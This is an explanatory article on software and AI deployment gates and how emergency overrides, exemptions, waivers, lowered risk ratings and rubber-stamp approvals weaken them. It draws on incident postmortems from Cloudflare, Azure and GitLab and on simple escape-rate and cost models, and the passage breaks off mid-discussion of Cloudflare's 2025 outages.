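# Emergency bypasses, exceptions and the weakening of deployment gates

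## What deployment gates do and the ways round them

A deployment gate is a check that a software change or an AI model must pass before it reaches users. Examples include test suites, reviews by colleagues, trial releases to a small group and a manager's signature. Companies use gates because changes can break things. In 2019 financial firms reported nearly 1,000 serious technology incidents to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and changes caused 17% of them, according to the FCA's *Implementing Technology Change* (2021).

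A bypass is any route by which a release reaches users without passing a gate that would normally apply. Engineers build some bypasses on purpose, for good reasons. Others grow out of habit, and the people who use them might not think of them as bypasses.

### One change on its way to users

Suppose a developer changes twenty lines of the code that calculates delivery dates on a shopping site. The change first goes through the build, which turns source code into something a machine can run. The build fails if the code has broken syntax or a missing component, but it can still succeed if the code calculates the wrong date.

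The next gate is a suite of automated tests. Each test runs a piece of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so the suite catches faults that somebody anticipated. In 2019 the network company Cloudflare knocked out its own service worldwide with a firewall rule that had passed every test. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) explains that the suite checked which web requests the rules blocked and which they let through, but had no test for runaway processor use.

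Then a colleague reads the change. Peer review can catch what no test covers, such as a misunderstanding of what the site is supposed to do, but it finds fewer bugs than its reputation suggests. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bird and Bacchelli's 2013 study of teams at Microsoft, found that reviews were less about defects than people expected. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) collects figures from other studies. In one, of the browser maker Mozilla, 54% of reviews missed bugs in the approved changes. In another, about 75% of the edits that reviewers prompted concerned maintainability (naming, readability, documentation) and the rest what the code did.

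Larger changes make this worse. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests, the bundles in which developers propose changes. Each extra file in a pull request lowered the odds of any given file drawing a comment by about 8.7%. Files that did draw comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. A large number of review comments is therefore poor evidence that a change is safe, though the comments may still have been useful, since difficult files probably attract both comments and bugs.

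In many companies the developer now files a change request, which is a ticket with a description, a risk rating, a rollout plan and a plan for undoing the change. A manager or a change advisory board approves it. This gate works well for catching coordination problems, such as two teams planning to alter the same database on the same night, or a missing plan for undoing the change. Board members rarely read the code, so they will usually miss a bug that produces the wrong delivery date.

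A staged rollout sends the change to a small share of machines or users first and widens only while health measures, such as error rates and response times, stay good. According to Graham-Cumming, Cloudflare's ordinary software goes first to a site that carries only its employees' traffic. Because the change now runs under real conditions, a staged rollout can catch faults that nobody imagined, provided they show up quickly and affect something the company measures.

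Health checks can miss a fault that takes time to cause a crash. On 29 October 2025, Microsoft's Azure Front Door service, which receives web traffic close to users and passes it on to customers' applications, sent out a faulty configuration change (a change to the settings or data that running software reads, as opposed to its code). Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) report in *Azure Front Door* that the faulty data passed every health check because the crash came from a clean-up task that ran later. By then the system had saved the bad data as its "last known good" copy, the one meant for recovery.

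At final sign-off, a named person reviews a summary of the accumulated evidence and decides whether to deploy. That person can weigh things that no automated check covers, such as a holiday weekend or an engineer's unease, but the decision can be no more reliable than the summary.

Releasing an AI model adds two kinds of evaluation to this chain. Capability evaluations measure what the model can do, especially what could help someone cause serious harm. Safety evaluations test how the model behaves and whether its safeguards work. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the company's Astra model at the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could still release the model under that result, but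 a release required stronger safeguards.

A high score on such an evaluation proves that the model has an ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers used weak tools or unhelpful instructions. The chain of gates also starts earlier than for ordinary software, because a model can do damage before any customer uses it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) therefore sets out safeguards for research and internal deployment as well as external release.

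### Gates that block and gates that advise

Some gates block a release. If the tests fail, the release software stops, and somebody has to fix the change or bypass the gate. Other gates are advisory. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends the safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. OpenAI says the group reads reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. These arrangements may change, because OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework by August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

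A committee with formal power falls somewhere between the two. OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit that its board's Safety and Security Committee has the authority to delay a release until its safety concerns are resolved. The members must choose to use that authority, whereas a failed test stops a release by default. At Anthropic, version 3.2 of the company's safety policy let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's change log. Neither power covers the release itself.

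The protection a blocking gate gives also depends on the rules about who may override it. On 9 October 2025, three weeks before the outage described above, Azure Front Door's protection system blocked some bad data. Tiwari and colleagues recount that engineers then cleaned up the stuck data by hand, which bypassed the protection. The data reached the next stage and caused failures, mainly in Europe and Africa.

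### Five ways a gate loses force

The most visible way round a deployment gate is the emergency override. When a live system is failing and the normal route takes hours, an engineer deploys the repair directly. Well-run companies build a bypass for these emergencies in advance, called a break-glass path, and normally log and review its use afterwards.

A company can also exempt a whole class of changes. Every change of that type can then take an expedited path, a faster release route with fewer checks, whether or not it is urgent. Companies often do this for configuration changes. In 2019, for example, Cloudflare let firewall rules skip its staged rollout so that it could respond quickly to new attacks.

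A waiver is an approved decision to release even though a required check failed or nobody ran it. If the check failed, the company is releasing despite evidence of a fault, whereas if nobody ran it, the company doesn't know whether there is one.

Lowering a change's risk rating is another way round a gate. Many companies match scrutiny to the rating, so a change that somebody marks "low" legitimately skips the board, the extra reviewer or the slow rollout. The rating can fall for poor reasons. At the Canadian telecom operator Rogers, the success of earlier phases lowered the rating of a later network change before the national outage of July 2022.

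Finally, people can approve changes without examining them, as when a reviewer just clicks the button or a board simply approves the whole list. People still go through the step, but it no longer changes what gets released. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined 2,870 pull requests that altered instruction files, the plain-language rules that tell AI coding agents how to behave in a project. About 72% of the changes got no substantive review, even though every pull request in the sample had at least one comment from someone other than its author. These files are an extreme case because no test suite can catch what the reviewer misses. For ordinary code, Yang and colleagues cite earlier studies that found bare "looks good to me" approvals in 18% of pull requests and shallow reviews in 14%.

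Overrides, exemptions and waivers leave a trace that an auditor can find, whether a log entry, a written procedure or a signed exception. Lowered ratings and unexamined approvals are harder to detect because every record looks correct. The change passed all the gates its rating required, or the required reviewer approved it on the required day. An auditor who only compares the paperwork with the rules will find full compliance. To find the weakness, the auditor has to check whether the rating was right or whether anyone read the change.

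### How many faults escape

Two quantities are enough for a rough model. The bypass share, b, is the share of all releases that do not go through the gate. The detection rate, d, is the share of faulty releases that the gate stops when people apply it. A faulty release escapes if it takes the bypass, or if it goes through the gate and the gate misses it. If bypassed changes are as risky as the rest, the share of faulty releases that escape is

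b + (1 − b)(1 − d).

If a gate stops nine in ten faulty releases (d = 0.90) and nothing bypasses it, 10% of faulty releases escape. If one release in ten bypasses the gate (b = 0.10), the share that escapes nearly doubles, to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19. Even raising d to 0.99 doesn't fully offset the bypass, because 10.9% of faulty releases still escape, more than with the original gate and no bypass.

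If bypassed changes are r times as likely to be faulty as the others, the share of all faults that come through the bypass is br / (br + 1 − b), which replaces b in the formula. For b = 0.10 and r = 3, that share is 0.30 / 1.20 = 0.25, and the escape rate is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 32.5%.

| Bypass share | Faults that escape, equal risk | Faults that escape, bypassed changes three times as risky |
|---|---|---|
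| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 14.5% | 22.3% |
| 0.10 | 19% | 32.5% |
| 0.20 | 28% | 48.6% |

The range is realistic, since emergency changes made up 3–5% of all changes at the firms that the FCA reviewed, and almost 20% at some of them. The model overstates how much gets through a bypass, because it assumes no checks at all and most emergency routes keep a few. But it understates the total if a company computes b from its own logs, because the company will count overrides and waivers and miss every change that escaped scrutiny through a low rating. Unexamined approvals are also missing from b because they lower d instead. A gate with no bypass whose detection rate has slipped to 0.81 lets through the same 19%.

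There are decent reasons to expect r to exceed one in practice. People who hurry have less time to think through side effects, they write fewer tests, and they often work on a system that is already misbehaving. *Hot Fixing in the Wild* (Hanna, Zamorano López and colleagues, 2026) compared urgent fixes with routine ones in open-source projects and found that urgent fixes had slightly fewer reviewers and up to 25% fewer changes to test files. But the urgent fixes were also much smaller. In one of the three samples, they added about 26 lines on average, against 90 for routine fixes. These findings are tentative because small language models identified the urgent fixes, and human checkers often disagreed with them.

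Large patches seem to be riskier than small ones. Castelluccio, An and Khomh (2017), in *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?*, studied patches that Mozilla moved ahead in the Firefox release schedule, each skipping one or more six-week testing periods. Between 7.9% and 8.8% of them, depending on the release channel, broke something that had worked before. The faulty patches were several times larger than the clean ones. Mozilla's release managers were surprised at how often fixes for crashes and security holes caused new faults, and suggested that urgency might have lowered the quality of those fixes. The failure rates cannot confirm this informed guess without a comparable rate for patches that were not rushed.

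In the FCA's data, however, emergency changes caused new incidents slightly less often than changes overall, at about 1.5% against 1.6%. The FCA suggests that staff may take more care in an emergency, or that a failure may not be recorded separately from the incident that was already open when they made the change. If the second explanation is the main one, the true rate is higher than 1.5%, but these data don't show by how much. The factor of three in the table is therefore an illustration, and a company would have to measure its own.

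### Postmortems as evidence

Much of what outsiders know about bypasses comes from postmortems. Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the response, the causes and the follow-up work meant to prevent a repeat. Good ones are candid, and they are often the only public description of how a company's gates work.

Postmortems cover failures, though. Google's list of common triggers for writing one consists of downtime, lost data, an engineer's emergency intervention, a slow recovery and a monitoring failure. If engineers used an override 200 times in a year and one use led to an outage, the public may read about that one but will not hear about the other 199. Postmortems can show how a bypass leads to an outage, but measuring how often this happens requires a count of all changes, like the FCA's.

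Companies also usually write the accounts of their own incidents. J. Paul Reed, an engineer at Netflix, argued in ACM Queue in 2019 that politics affects what counts as an incident and what gets reported. The most common postmortem template he found often serves to record that the organisation "did something". Accounts can also change. Just after the Azure outage of 29 October, Microsoft blamed a software defect that let deployments bypass safety validation, InfoQ (2025) reported. In December, Tiwari and colleagues wrote that the change had passed all the health checks. In the terms used above, the first account describes a bypass and the second a missed detection, and these problems need different fixes. The December account is probably more accurate because it followed more investigation, but outsiders have little means of checking. A company's admission that its engineers went round a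 working safeguard deserves more trust than an excuse, because the company gains little by inventing such an admission.

Hindsight is harder to correct for, because readers of a postmortem already know which warning mattered, while the people on duty saw it among dozens of others that came to nothing. Google asks postmortem writers to assume that everyone acted sensibly on the information they had, which helps with blame but does not recover the other warnings. An engineer's worried message from the day before a bad release is much weaker evidence than it appears if similar messages preceded most good releases.

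## Emergency override paths and when to use them

Companies build break-glass paths mainly because the normal route is too slow in an emergency, but the gate itself can also break. If the servers that run the tests are down, no change can pass, including the fix for those servers. *Break Glass in Case of Emergency* (2024) describes how a former engineer at the software company Yext came to accept the need for such paths. The engineer used to believe that a good pipeline (the automated chain of build, tests and rollout) left most staff with no need to touch live systems directly. Other reliability engineers, asked how they handled emergencies, overwhelmingly replied that a team will always need an override.

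### How break-glass paths work

Google Cloud's Binary Authorization, a gate for container images (programs packaged with everything they need to run), has one of the simplest designs. The customer writes a policy listing the acceptable images, and the system blocks any others from starting. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* demonstrates an override. An engineer sets the policy to reject everything, tries to start an image and gets an error. The engineer then sets the label "break-glass" to "true" in the file that describes the deployment and submits it again, and the image starts.

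The software writes every use of the label to an audit log, even when the image would have passed the policy anyway. The engineer therefore can't forget to report the override, and the company can set each entry to trigger an alert. Logging the harmless cases also helps when a team copies the label into its standard template. Every image may comply with the policy for months, but the log will show that the gate is off. The procedure involves no second person, so it restrains people only if somebody reads the log.

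GitLab, a code-hosting company, has a more elaborate override path for the settings of its own servers, which it manages with Chef, a tool that configures machines from written instructions. Engineers normally merge a change on GitLab.com, and the system copies it to a second, read-only site that applies it to the servers. GitLab's *Break-glass* runbook, a written procedure for operators, is for when GitLab.com's pipeline is broken. Engineers may use it only during an incident at one of the two highest severity levels, and only if the repair needs a Chef change.

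The engineer writes the fix on the second site and switches off the automatic copying, because the next copy could erase the fix without warning. Someone with owner access then turns on merge requests there (GitLab's name for pull requests). The engineer may merge the change without finding a colleague to review it, but must immediately record the unreviewed merge in the incident timeline. The pipeline still automatically applies the change to staging, a rehearsal copy of the live system, and then to the live servers only if that succeeds.

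Afterwards the engineer disables merge requests again, submits the same change on GitLab.com, and turns the copying back on once that version is merged. A follow-up issue records what was deployed, when and by whom. The name matters because the runbook lets people without owner access use a shared administrator account, and an automatic log might then identify only the account.

Yext had three overrides. Engineers could flag a change "To Be Reviewed" and skip code review, promote a build that had failed its tests, or deploy to live systems from a laptop after a loud warning. For laptop deployments, a monitoring service read the live system's event logs and opened a ticket whenever a package had arrived from outside the pipeline. The team had to record its reason and deploy again through the pipeline within seven days.

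This monitoring checks what is actually running, so it catches engineers who habitually deploy from a laptop without telling anyone. The seven-day rule helps prevent emergency fixes from being lost. A program built on a laptop may contain code that never reached the shared repository, in which case the next ordinary release would remove the fix without anyone noticing. Redeployment forces the team to put the fix in the repository and run it through the tests, though seven days is still a long time to leave an unchecked change live.

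Google's site reliability engineers try to make overrides rare by offering other options first. In *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, Beekley and Bird (2022) describe the order their privacy and security team follows. Automation makes most changes. If no automation exists, an engineer uses a tool that limits what can go wrong. If no such tool exists, the engineer sends a colleague the exact command and the reason for it, and the colleague's approval lets that command run once.

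An engineer should use break-glass access only as a last resort, when an incident requires an immediate change, the tools are down or can't make that change, and the approval system is down too. The engineer must also be someone who should have access to the system being changed. Another team follows up on every use and asks for the reason.

The one-time approval probably does a lot to keep break-glass use rare, because it takes only about a minute and an engineer in a hurry has little reason to bypass it. After the team made this order compulsory, its use of peer-approved manual commands fell by half from the year before. That figure covers only one team and excludes break-glass uses.

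Many banks and government offices rely on formal change management as well. ITIL, the most widely used framework for running IT services, divides changes into three types. Standard changes are routine, and managers authorise them in advance. Normal changes go through assessment and approval. Emergency changes have to happen as soon as possible, for example to end an outage or close a security hole. A small group that can meet at short notice, traditionally called the emergency change advisory board, approves them. Under ITIL, staff do as much of the usual testing as time allows and may finish the paperwork later.

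After the change, reviewers check whether it worked, complete the missing records and ask whether the emergency was real. The last question matters because the requester's own claim of urgency determines how much scrutiny the change gets. A manager who missed the deadline for the weekly board meeting can call an ordinary change an emergency. In the FCA's review, almost 20% of changes at some firms were emergencies. Those firms may have had fragile systems, or their staff may have used the category to save time, and someone has to read the individual cases to find out which.

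### When the path is too hard to use

A documented override can fail when people need it. On 2 July 2019, a faulty firewall rule caused a worldwide Cloudflare outage. Engineers identified the firewall as the source at 14:00 UTC and at 14:02 discussed using a "global terminate", a built-in switch that turns off one component everywhere. According to Graham-Cumming, a team member managed to use it at 14:07, and traffic was back to normal by 14:09.

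Part of the five-minute gap came from trouble logging in. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products, and those were down, so staff could not get into the control panel. They had to use a bypass that they had rarely practised. Once the panel was back, some engineers still had no access because a security feature disables the credentials of people who seldom use the panel. This makes sense for ordinary accounts, since thieves can use idle credentials unnoticed. But staff rarely use emergency tools, so an inactivity rule tends to lock out the people who will need them.

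The five-minute delay was a fairly small part of the 27-minute outage. Without the switch, the outage could have been much longer, because the ordinary way to undo the rule required two complete builds of the firewall's rules.

Graham-Cumming noted that staff should drill on the bypass, but his published list of repairs included no training. Nearly seven years later, Cloudflare was still fixing the same weakness. It reported in 2026 that only a handful of people had been able to use its break-glass paths, which gave access to few tools. After two more global outages in late 2025, the company reviewed the tools engineers need to see, debug and change the live system. It then built backup ways to authorise access to 18 key services. Small teams tried them first, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 people took part in a drill.

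The drill is probably the most valuable part of this repair, because Cloudflare already had a bypass in 2019 but staff didn't know it well. Cloudflare's account gives no times for the drill, so outsiders can't tell how much faster staff would be now.

Letting more people open an emergency path also gives attackers more accounts to try to steal. Beekley and Bird's team limits this risk by giving nobody permanent access to live systems. Its members also use the break-glass procedure periodically to stay familiar with it.

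### When the path is too easy to use

Microsoft had the opposite problem on 9 October 2025, when the manual cleanup described in the previous section overrode Azure Front Door's protection system. According to Tiwari and colleagues, a customer's configuration change on 7 October had triggered a defect in the service's management software, which then produced metadata that some servers could not handle. After the cleanup bypassed the protection system, the metadata spread beyond the canary sites (the few locations that receive changes first) and crashed servers.

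The cleanup began at 07:30 UTC and customers started to lose service at 07:50, according to Azure's *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025). Failures peaked at 09:15. Availability had fully recovered by 12:50, but Microsoft kept the incident open until 16:00 because some connections may still have been slow. Tiwari and colleagues put the impact on availability at about 6% in Europe and 16% in Africa.

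Nothing in the timeline suggests an emergency before the cleanup. The protection system was containing the bad metadata, and the first customer impact came 20 minutes after engineers intervened. Under Beekley and Bird's conditions, the engineers could not have used break-glass access, because no incident required an immediate change. They may not have thought of the cleanup as an override, since clearing out bad data feels like routine maintenance. But the cleanup changed what the servers read, and a gate needs to cover every operation that does that.

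Microsoft's fix means engineers can no longer choose to bypass the protection system. The system is now "always-on", and the company's tools and procedures prevent bypasses in every situation, including internal maintenance. Any cleanup must pass the same stages and health checks as an ordinary configuration change. Microsoft also slowed its rollouts.

An absolute rule like this is easy to enforce and fits the incident well, but it leaves engineers no quick route if the protection system malfunctions or blocks a good repair. Microsoft has reduced that risk by letting engineers return to any earlier "last known good" configuration with one click. An old configuration is usually safer than a new one because it has already run under real traffic, but it won't help if the emergency requires something new, such as a defence against a fresh attack.

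### When speed is worth the risk

A team should skip the gate when the harm it avoids by moving faster exceeds the added risk of failure. Suppose skipping the gate saves T hours. Let h be the chance per hour that the harm occurs while the fix waits, and L the loss if it does. Let q be the added chance that the change causes an outage because it skipped the gate, and C the cost of that outage. As long as the chances are small, skipping pays when

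h × T × L > q × C.

In this example, which uses invented but plausible figures, a deployment gate would delay a security fix by 12 hours. Skipping the gate adds a 1% chance of a $5 million outage, an expected cost of $50,000. A successful attack would cost $10 million. If attackers are already active and have a 0.2% chance of success per hour, a 12-hour wait carries a 2.4% chance of a successful attack, an expected cost of about $240,000. Waiting therefore has the higher expected cost, and the team should skip the gate.

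If a flaw has a 1.4% chance of exploitation spread evenly over 30 days, deploying the fix twelve hours sooner removes only a sixtieth of that risk, which saves about $2,300. Skipping the gate would cost more than 20 times that amount.

| Case | Chance of attack per hour | Value of 12 hours saved | Expected cost of skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers already active | 0.2% | $240,000 | $50,000 |
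| Break-even | 0.042% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 1.4% chance over 30 days | 0.0019% | $2,300 | $50,000 |

The break-even rate is roughly a one-in-four chance of exploitation within 30 days, which is very high for a newly published flaw. Engineers can't estimate h precisely during an incident, but the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 100, so they usually need to know only whether attackers are using the flaw and whether the company's own systems are exposed.

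During an outage the harm is already happening, so the main uncertainty is whether the fix will work. If the outage costs $100,000 an hour, a fix that is sure to end it an hour sooner justifies the $50,000. A fix with a one-in-three chance of doing so is worth about $33,000, which is not enough to justify it.

The 1.4% comes from *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) by VulnCheck, a security firm that tracks attacks. VulnCheck found first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. The figure covers attacks on anyone. A company has no risk from a flaw in software it doesn't run, but its risk from a flaw in a popular program that is open to the internet may be far above the average.

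Spreading the full 1.4% over 30 days probably overstates the typical urgency. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted roughly 200 flaws with evidence of exploitation within 31 days of publication, about 0.6% of the half-year's total. At that rate, the 12 hours are worth around $900.

Attackers exploit a few flaws almost immediately, much sooner than average. An estimated 100,000 medical providers use OpenEMR, free software for patient records. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that attackers began exploiting five of its flaws within 24 hours of the flaws receiving official numbers on 8 November 2026. VulnCheck observed this on deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, which recorded more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days. A clinic with an exposed copy would have been right to patch first and test afterwards. It could not have relied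 on the US government's list of exploited flaws for a warning, because the list still included no OpenEMR flaws in early December.

Teams can also usually run part of the gate instead of skipping it entirely. Suppose a one-hour trial on a few machines would remove four-fifths of the added outage risk. With attackers already active, the hour costs $20,000 in exposure and the remaining outage risk costs $10,000, for a total of $30,000, compared with $50,000 for skipping everything and $240,000 for waiting for the full gate. GitLab's path similarly drops the reviewer but keeps the staging run.

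### When emergencies multiply

A company can review each override carefully if it has only a few a year. In 2026, AI tools began finding security flaws much faster than people had, and many more fixes were presented as urgent.

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that by 13 November VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries in 2026 in the CVE catalogue, the public register of known software flaws. Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Loupia (2026) reports in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* that VulnCheck believes researchers found most of the new flaws with AI's help. This is plausible but hard to confirm. In its half-year report, VulnCheck identified only 1,061 flaws as found with AI tools, perhaps because researchers often don't disclose their methods. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%,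 about the same share as for flaws in general.

The patches that companies must install have multiplied too. Cisco's security researchers counted an average of about 100 Microsoft patches a month before June 2026 and 1,415 in October, according to Hinton (2026) in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. The researchers rated 85 of the October flaws critical, and attackers had exploited one. They also found that the number of published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%.

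Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Monthly disclosures doubled over those eight months. VulnCheck found almost no change in the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication. The sources measure different things, but all show exploitation growing more slowly than discovery. The average new flaw is therefore less urgent than a year ago, although many more are being disclosed.

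Suppose a company receives 100 patches at once, each with the outage risk from the earlier example. Rushing all of them has an expected cost of $5 million and, if the risks are independent, a 63% chance of causing at least one outage. If every flaw is average, rushing them is worth only about $230,000. If attackers are using two of the flaws, rushing those two patches gains $480,000 for an expected cost of $100,000, and the other 98 should still go through the gate.

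Speed was probably worth the risk in the October emergency in PHP, a programming language behind some 70% of websites. Researchers had found several PHP bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif built working attacks in 2026 with some help from AI. The PHP team released emergency fixes on 21 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports a first attempted attack on 17 October and mass activity soon after the fixes came out.

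Releasing a fix can create an emergency for everyone who hasn't installed it, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw and exploit it. Google's researchers told Greig that AI may be making this comparison easier.

Some of the delay that day had nothing to do with deployment gates. Operators had to work out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new package and how to tell that it had arrived, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Some operators could take affected services offline until staff could patch them, an option that advice collected in Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026) suggested considering. A few hours offline loses visitors, but it avoids the attack and gives the team time to test the patch.

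Whittaker judged that a wave of mass hacks had been largely averted, while Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted. The lack of a disaster cannot settle this, since either fast patching or an exaggerated threat could explain it. The emergency response was reasonable given what people knew on 21 October, when attacks were already under way. Emergency patching did not become automatic. Five days later, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* that another PHP flaw that could let attackers run their own code had received no emergency patch.

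A run of outages in November made people ask whether the rush to patch was itself causing failures. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), lists the outages. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours on 13 November. JPMorgan Chase had transaction delays on 16 November, and Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA) had outages on 17 November. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them.

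The NSA's outage has the clearest connection to patching. The agency said an internal classified network had gone down during scheduled routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up", including at the NSA. Both statements can be true if staff installed the patches during planned maintenance. In that case the patches may have gone through the normal process, and neither statement shows that anyone skipped a check.

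The evidence about the banks is weaker. Three unnamed people told The Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had blamed rushed fixes in private talks with members of Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, repeats this but says her outlet has not verified it. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also linked the bank and NSA outages to botched patches. JPMorgan itself blamed a software bug. Microsoft traced its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun rolling out over the summer, which does not look like a rushed patch. Patching probably caused the NSA's outage and may have contributed to the banks', but it is unlikely to explain the whole series.

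Forlini's interviews suggest that rushing the checks at a deployment gate may be a greater danger than overriding them. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told her that there are so many updates that teams don't always have time to test each one fully. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws, on top of 3,000 of its own staff. More people can install more patches, but newcomers are less likely to know what a given patch will break.

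Suppose, using the previous section's model, that a company makes 1,000 changes a month, 40 of them emergencies that skip the gate, and that the gate stops nine in ten of the faulty releases it checks. About 13.6% of faulty releases then reach users. If the company adds 200 rushed patches a month that also skip the gate, its bypass share rises from 4% to 20% and the escape rate rises to 28%. About two and a half times as many faulty releases reach users each month, even if the patches are no riskier than other changes. The company also has to do 240 after-the-fact reviews a month instead of 40. If nobody has time for them, the company won't find out which emergencies were real.

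Cisco's researchers and Steinhauer expect the surge to ease once AI has worked through old code, but Google's researchers expect further growth in the short to medium term. Either way, the gate is seldom the reason a patch is late. According to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), the median time to patch a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days in Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. Skipping a 12-hour gate would shorten those 43 days by about 1%. Most companies could save far more time by finding out sooner which machines need the patch and fixing the flaws under attack first.

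## Change types exempted from the full gate

Engineers usually have to justify using an emergency override, but not using an expedited path. Besides configuration changes, companies often use expedited paths for security content, the rules and patterns that a security product uses to recognise attacks.

Exemptions for whole types of change tend to begin with real emergencies. A new attack appears, the company has a defence ready, and the normal rollout would take hours or days, so engineers build a faster route. They then have to decide which changes may use it. Someone would have to judge urgency each time, whereas software can immediately identify a firewall rule, so the company lets all firewall rules use the faster route. Most are routine, but they now go out as fast as the urgent ones, and after a few years staff think of the fast route as the normal way to release a rule.

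Exempting configuration changes seems reasonable because engineers put values in settings files so that they can adjust them quickly, without releasing new software, and they can usually reverse a change just as fast. There can also be too many changes for people to examine. In 2019 Quicksilver, which distributes settings across Cloudflare's network, carried about 350 changes a second, according to Graham-Cumming.

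People also see configuration as harmless because it is "only data". But the data a program reads can determine which parts of the program run, how much memory they need and how long they take. A program can work for years and then crash the first time it reads an empty field or an overlong list. Its code may have passed every gate because nobody had tested it with that input.

### Cloudflare from 2019 to 2026

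Cloudflare's firewall blocks malicious requests before they reach customers' websites. On 2 July 2019 an engineer changed a rule for detecting cross-site scripting, an attack that plants hostile code in a web page. A colleague approved the change, the tests passed, and at 13:42 UTC the system released it automatically. The rule wasn't urgent, and the team planned to run it in "simulate" mode, which measures what a rule would have caught without blocking anything.

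Servers have to run a rule even when it is only simulated, and this one used up the processors on Cloudflare's servers. Quicksilver, the company's distribution system, delivered 99% of changes to every machine worldwide within 2.29 seconds. The first alert came three minutes after the release, and Cloudflare soon lost about 80% of its traffic.

The fault was in a regular expression, a pattern that describes the text to look for. The critical part matched any text, followed by any text, followed by an equals sign. A line can be split into "any text" and "any text" in many ways, and the firewall tried them in turn. Graham-Cumming counts 23 steps to match the three characters "x=x", and 555 steps when 20 x's follow the equals sign. Engineers store a regular expression as data, but in practice it is a small program, and a slightly longer input can multiply the steps it takes. Cloudflare engineers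 had mistakenly removed a safeguard against this a few weeks earlier.

The deployment that day followed the written procedure, which let the team release any firewall rule worldwide at once, emergency or not. The team had handled 476 change requests for these rules in 60 days, about one every three hours. Ordinary software went first to employees, then to some non-paying customers, then to three test sites and finally to everyone. Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks*, an outside analysis of the outage, points out that not every rule needed to go out quickly, but that the firewall had no way to release one gradually.

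As one of seven fixes, Cloudflare promised to put firewall rules through the same staged rollout as its software, while keeping the ability to release a rule worldwide during an active attack. This was the right fix because it reserved the fast route for urgent changes. The company had already restored the lost safeguard and inspected all 3,868 rules for similar faults. It set July deadlines for adding performance tests and replacing the regular-expression engine, but no deadline for the staged rollout.

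Cloudflare seems to have kept part of that promise. Cloudflare's *Change log* describes a seven-day release cycle for firewall rules, with separate emergency releases for new vulnerabilities. New and updated rules only log matches for their first week, according to Cloudflare's *Changelog for managed rulesets*. The company labels emergency releases, such as the one on 15 May 2026 against attacks on the web server nginx (Cloudflare, 2026), so anyone can count how often it uses the fast route.

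Logging limits a rule's effect on traffic but not the number of servers that run it. The rule that took down the network in 2019 wasn't blocking anything either. Only a gradual release across servers would have contained it, and firewall rules probably didn't have one before 2026. In 2019 they were distributed through the same system as other configuration, and Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), its repair plan from that December, acknowledges that the company had not applied its staged method to configuration changes.

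The 2019 promise also covered only firewall rules. Other systems could still change the whole network at once, including the one that records where each service runs. Cloudflare (2025) reported that an error in that system took down 1.1.1.1, a public service that looks up internet addresses, for 62 minutes on 14 July 2025. CyberInsider's *Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 DNS resolver went dark due to internal misconfiguration* reports that engineers had reviewed and approved the change, but the old system had no gradual rollout or health monitoring.

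A much larger outage followed on 18 November 2025. It came from Bot Management, a product that scores how likely each web request is to be automated. The scoring model reads a "feature file", which lists the traits it uses. Software regenerated this file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network, because attackers change their tactics quickly (Cloudflare, 2025). That is 288 automatic releases a day, so nobody was judging whether any particular one was urgent.

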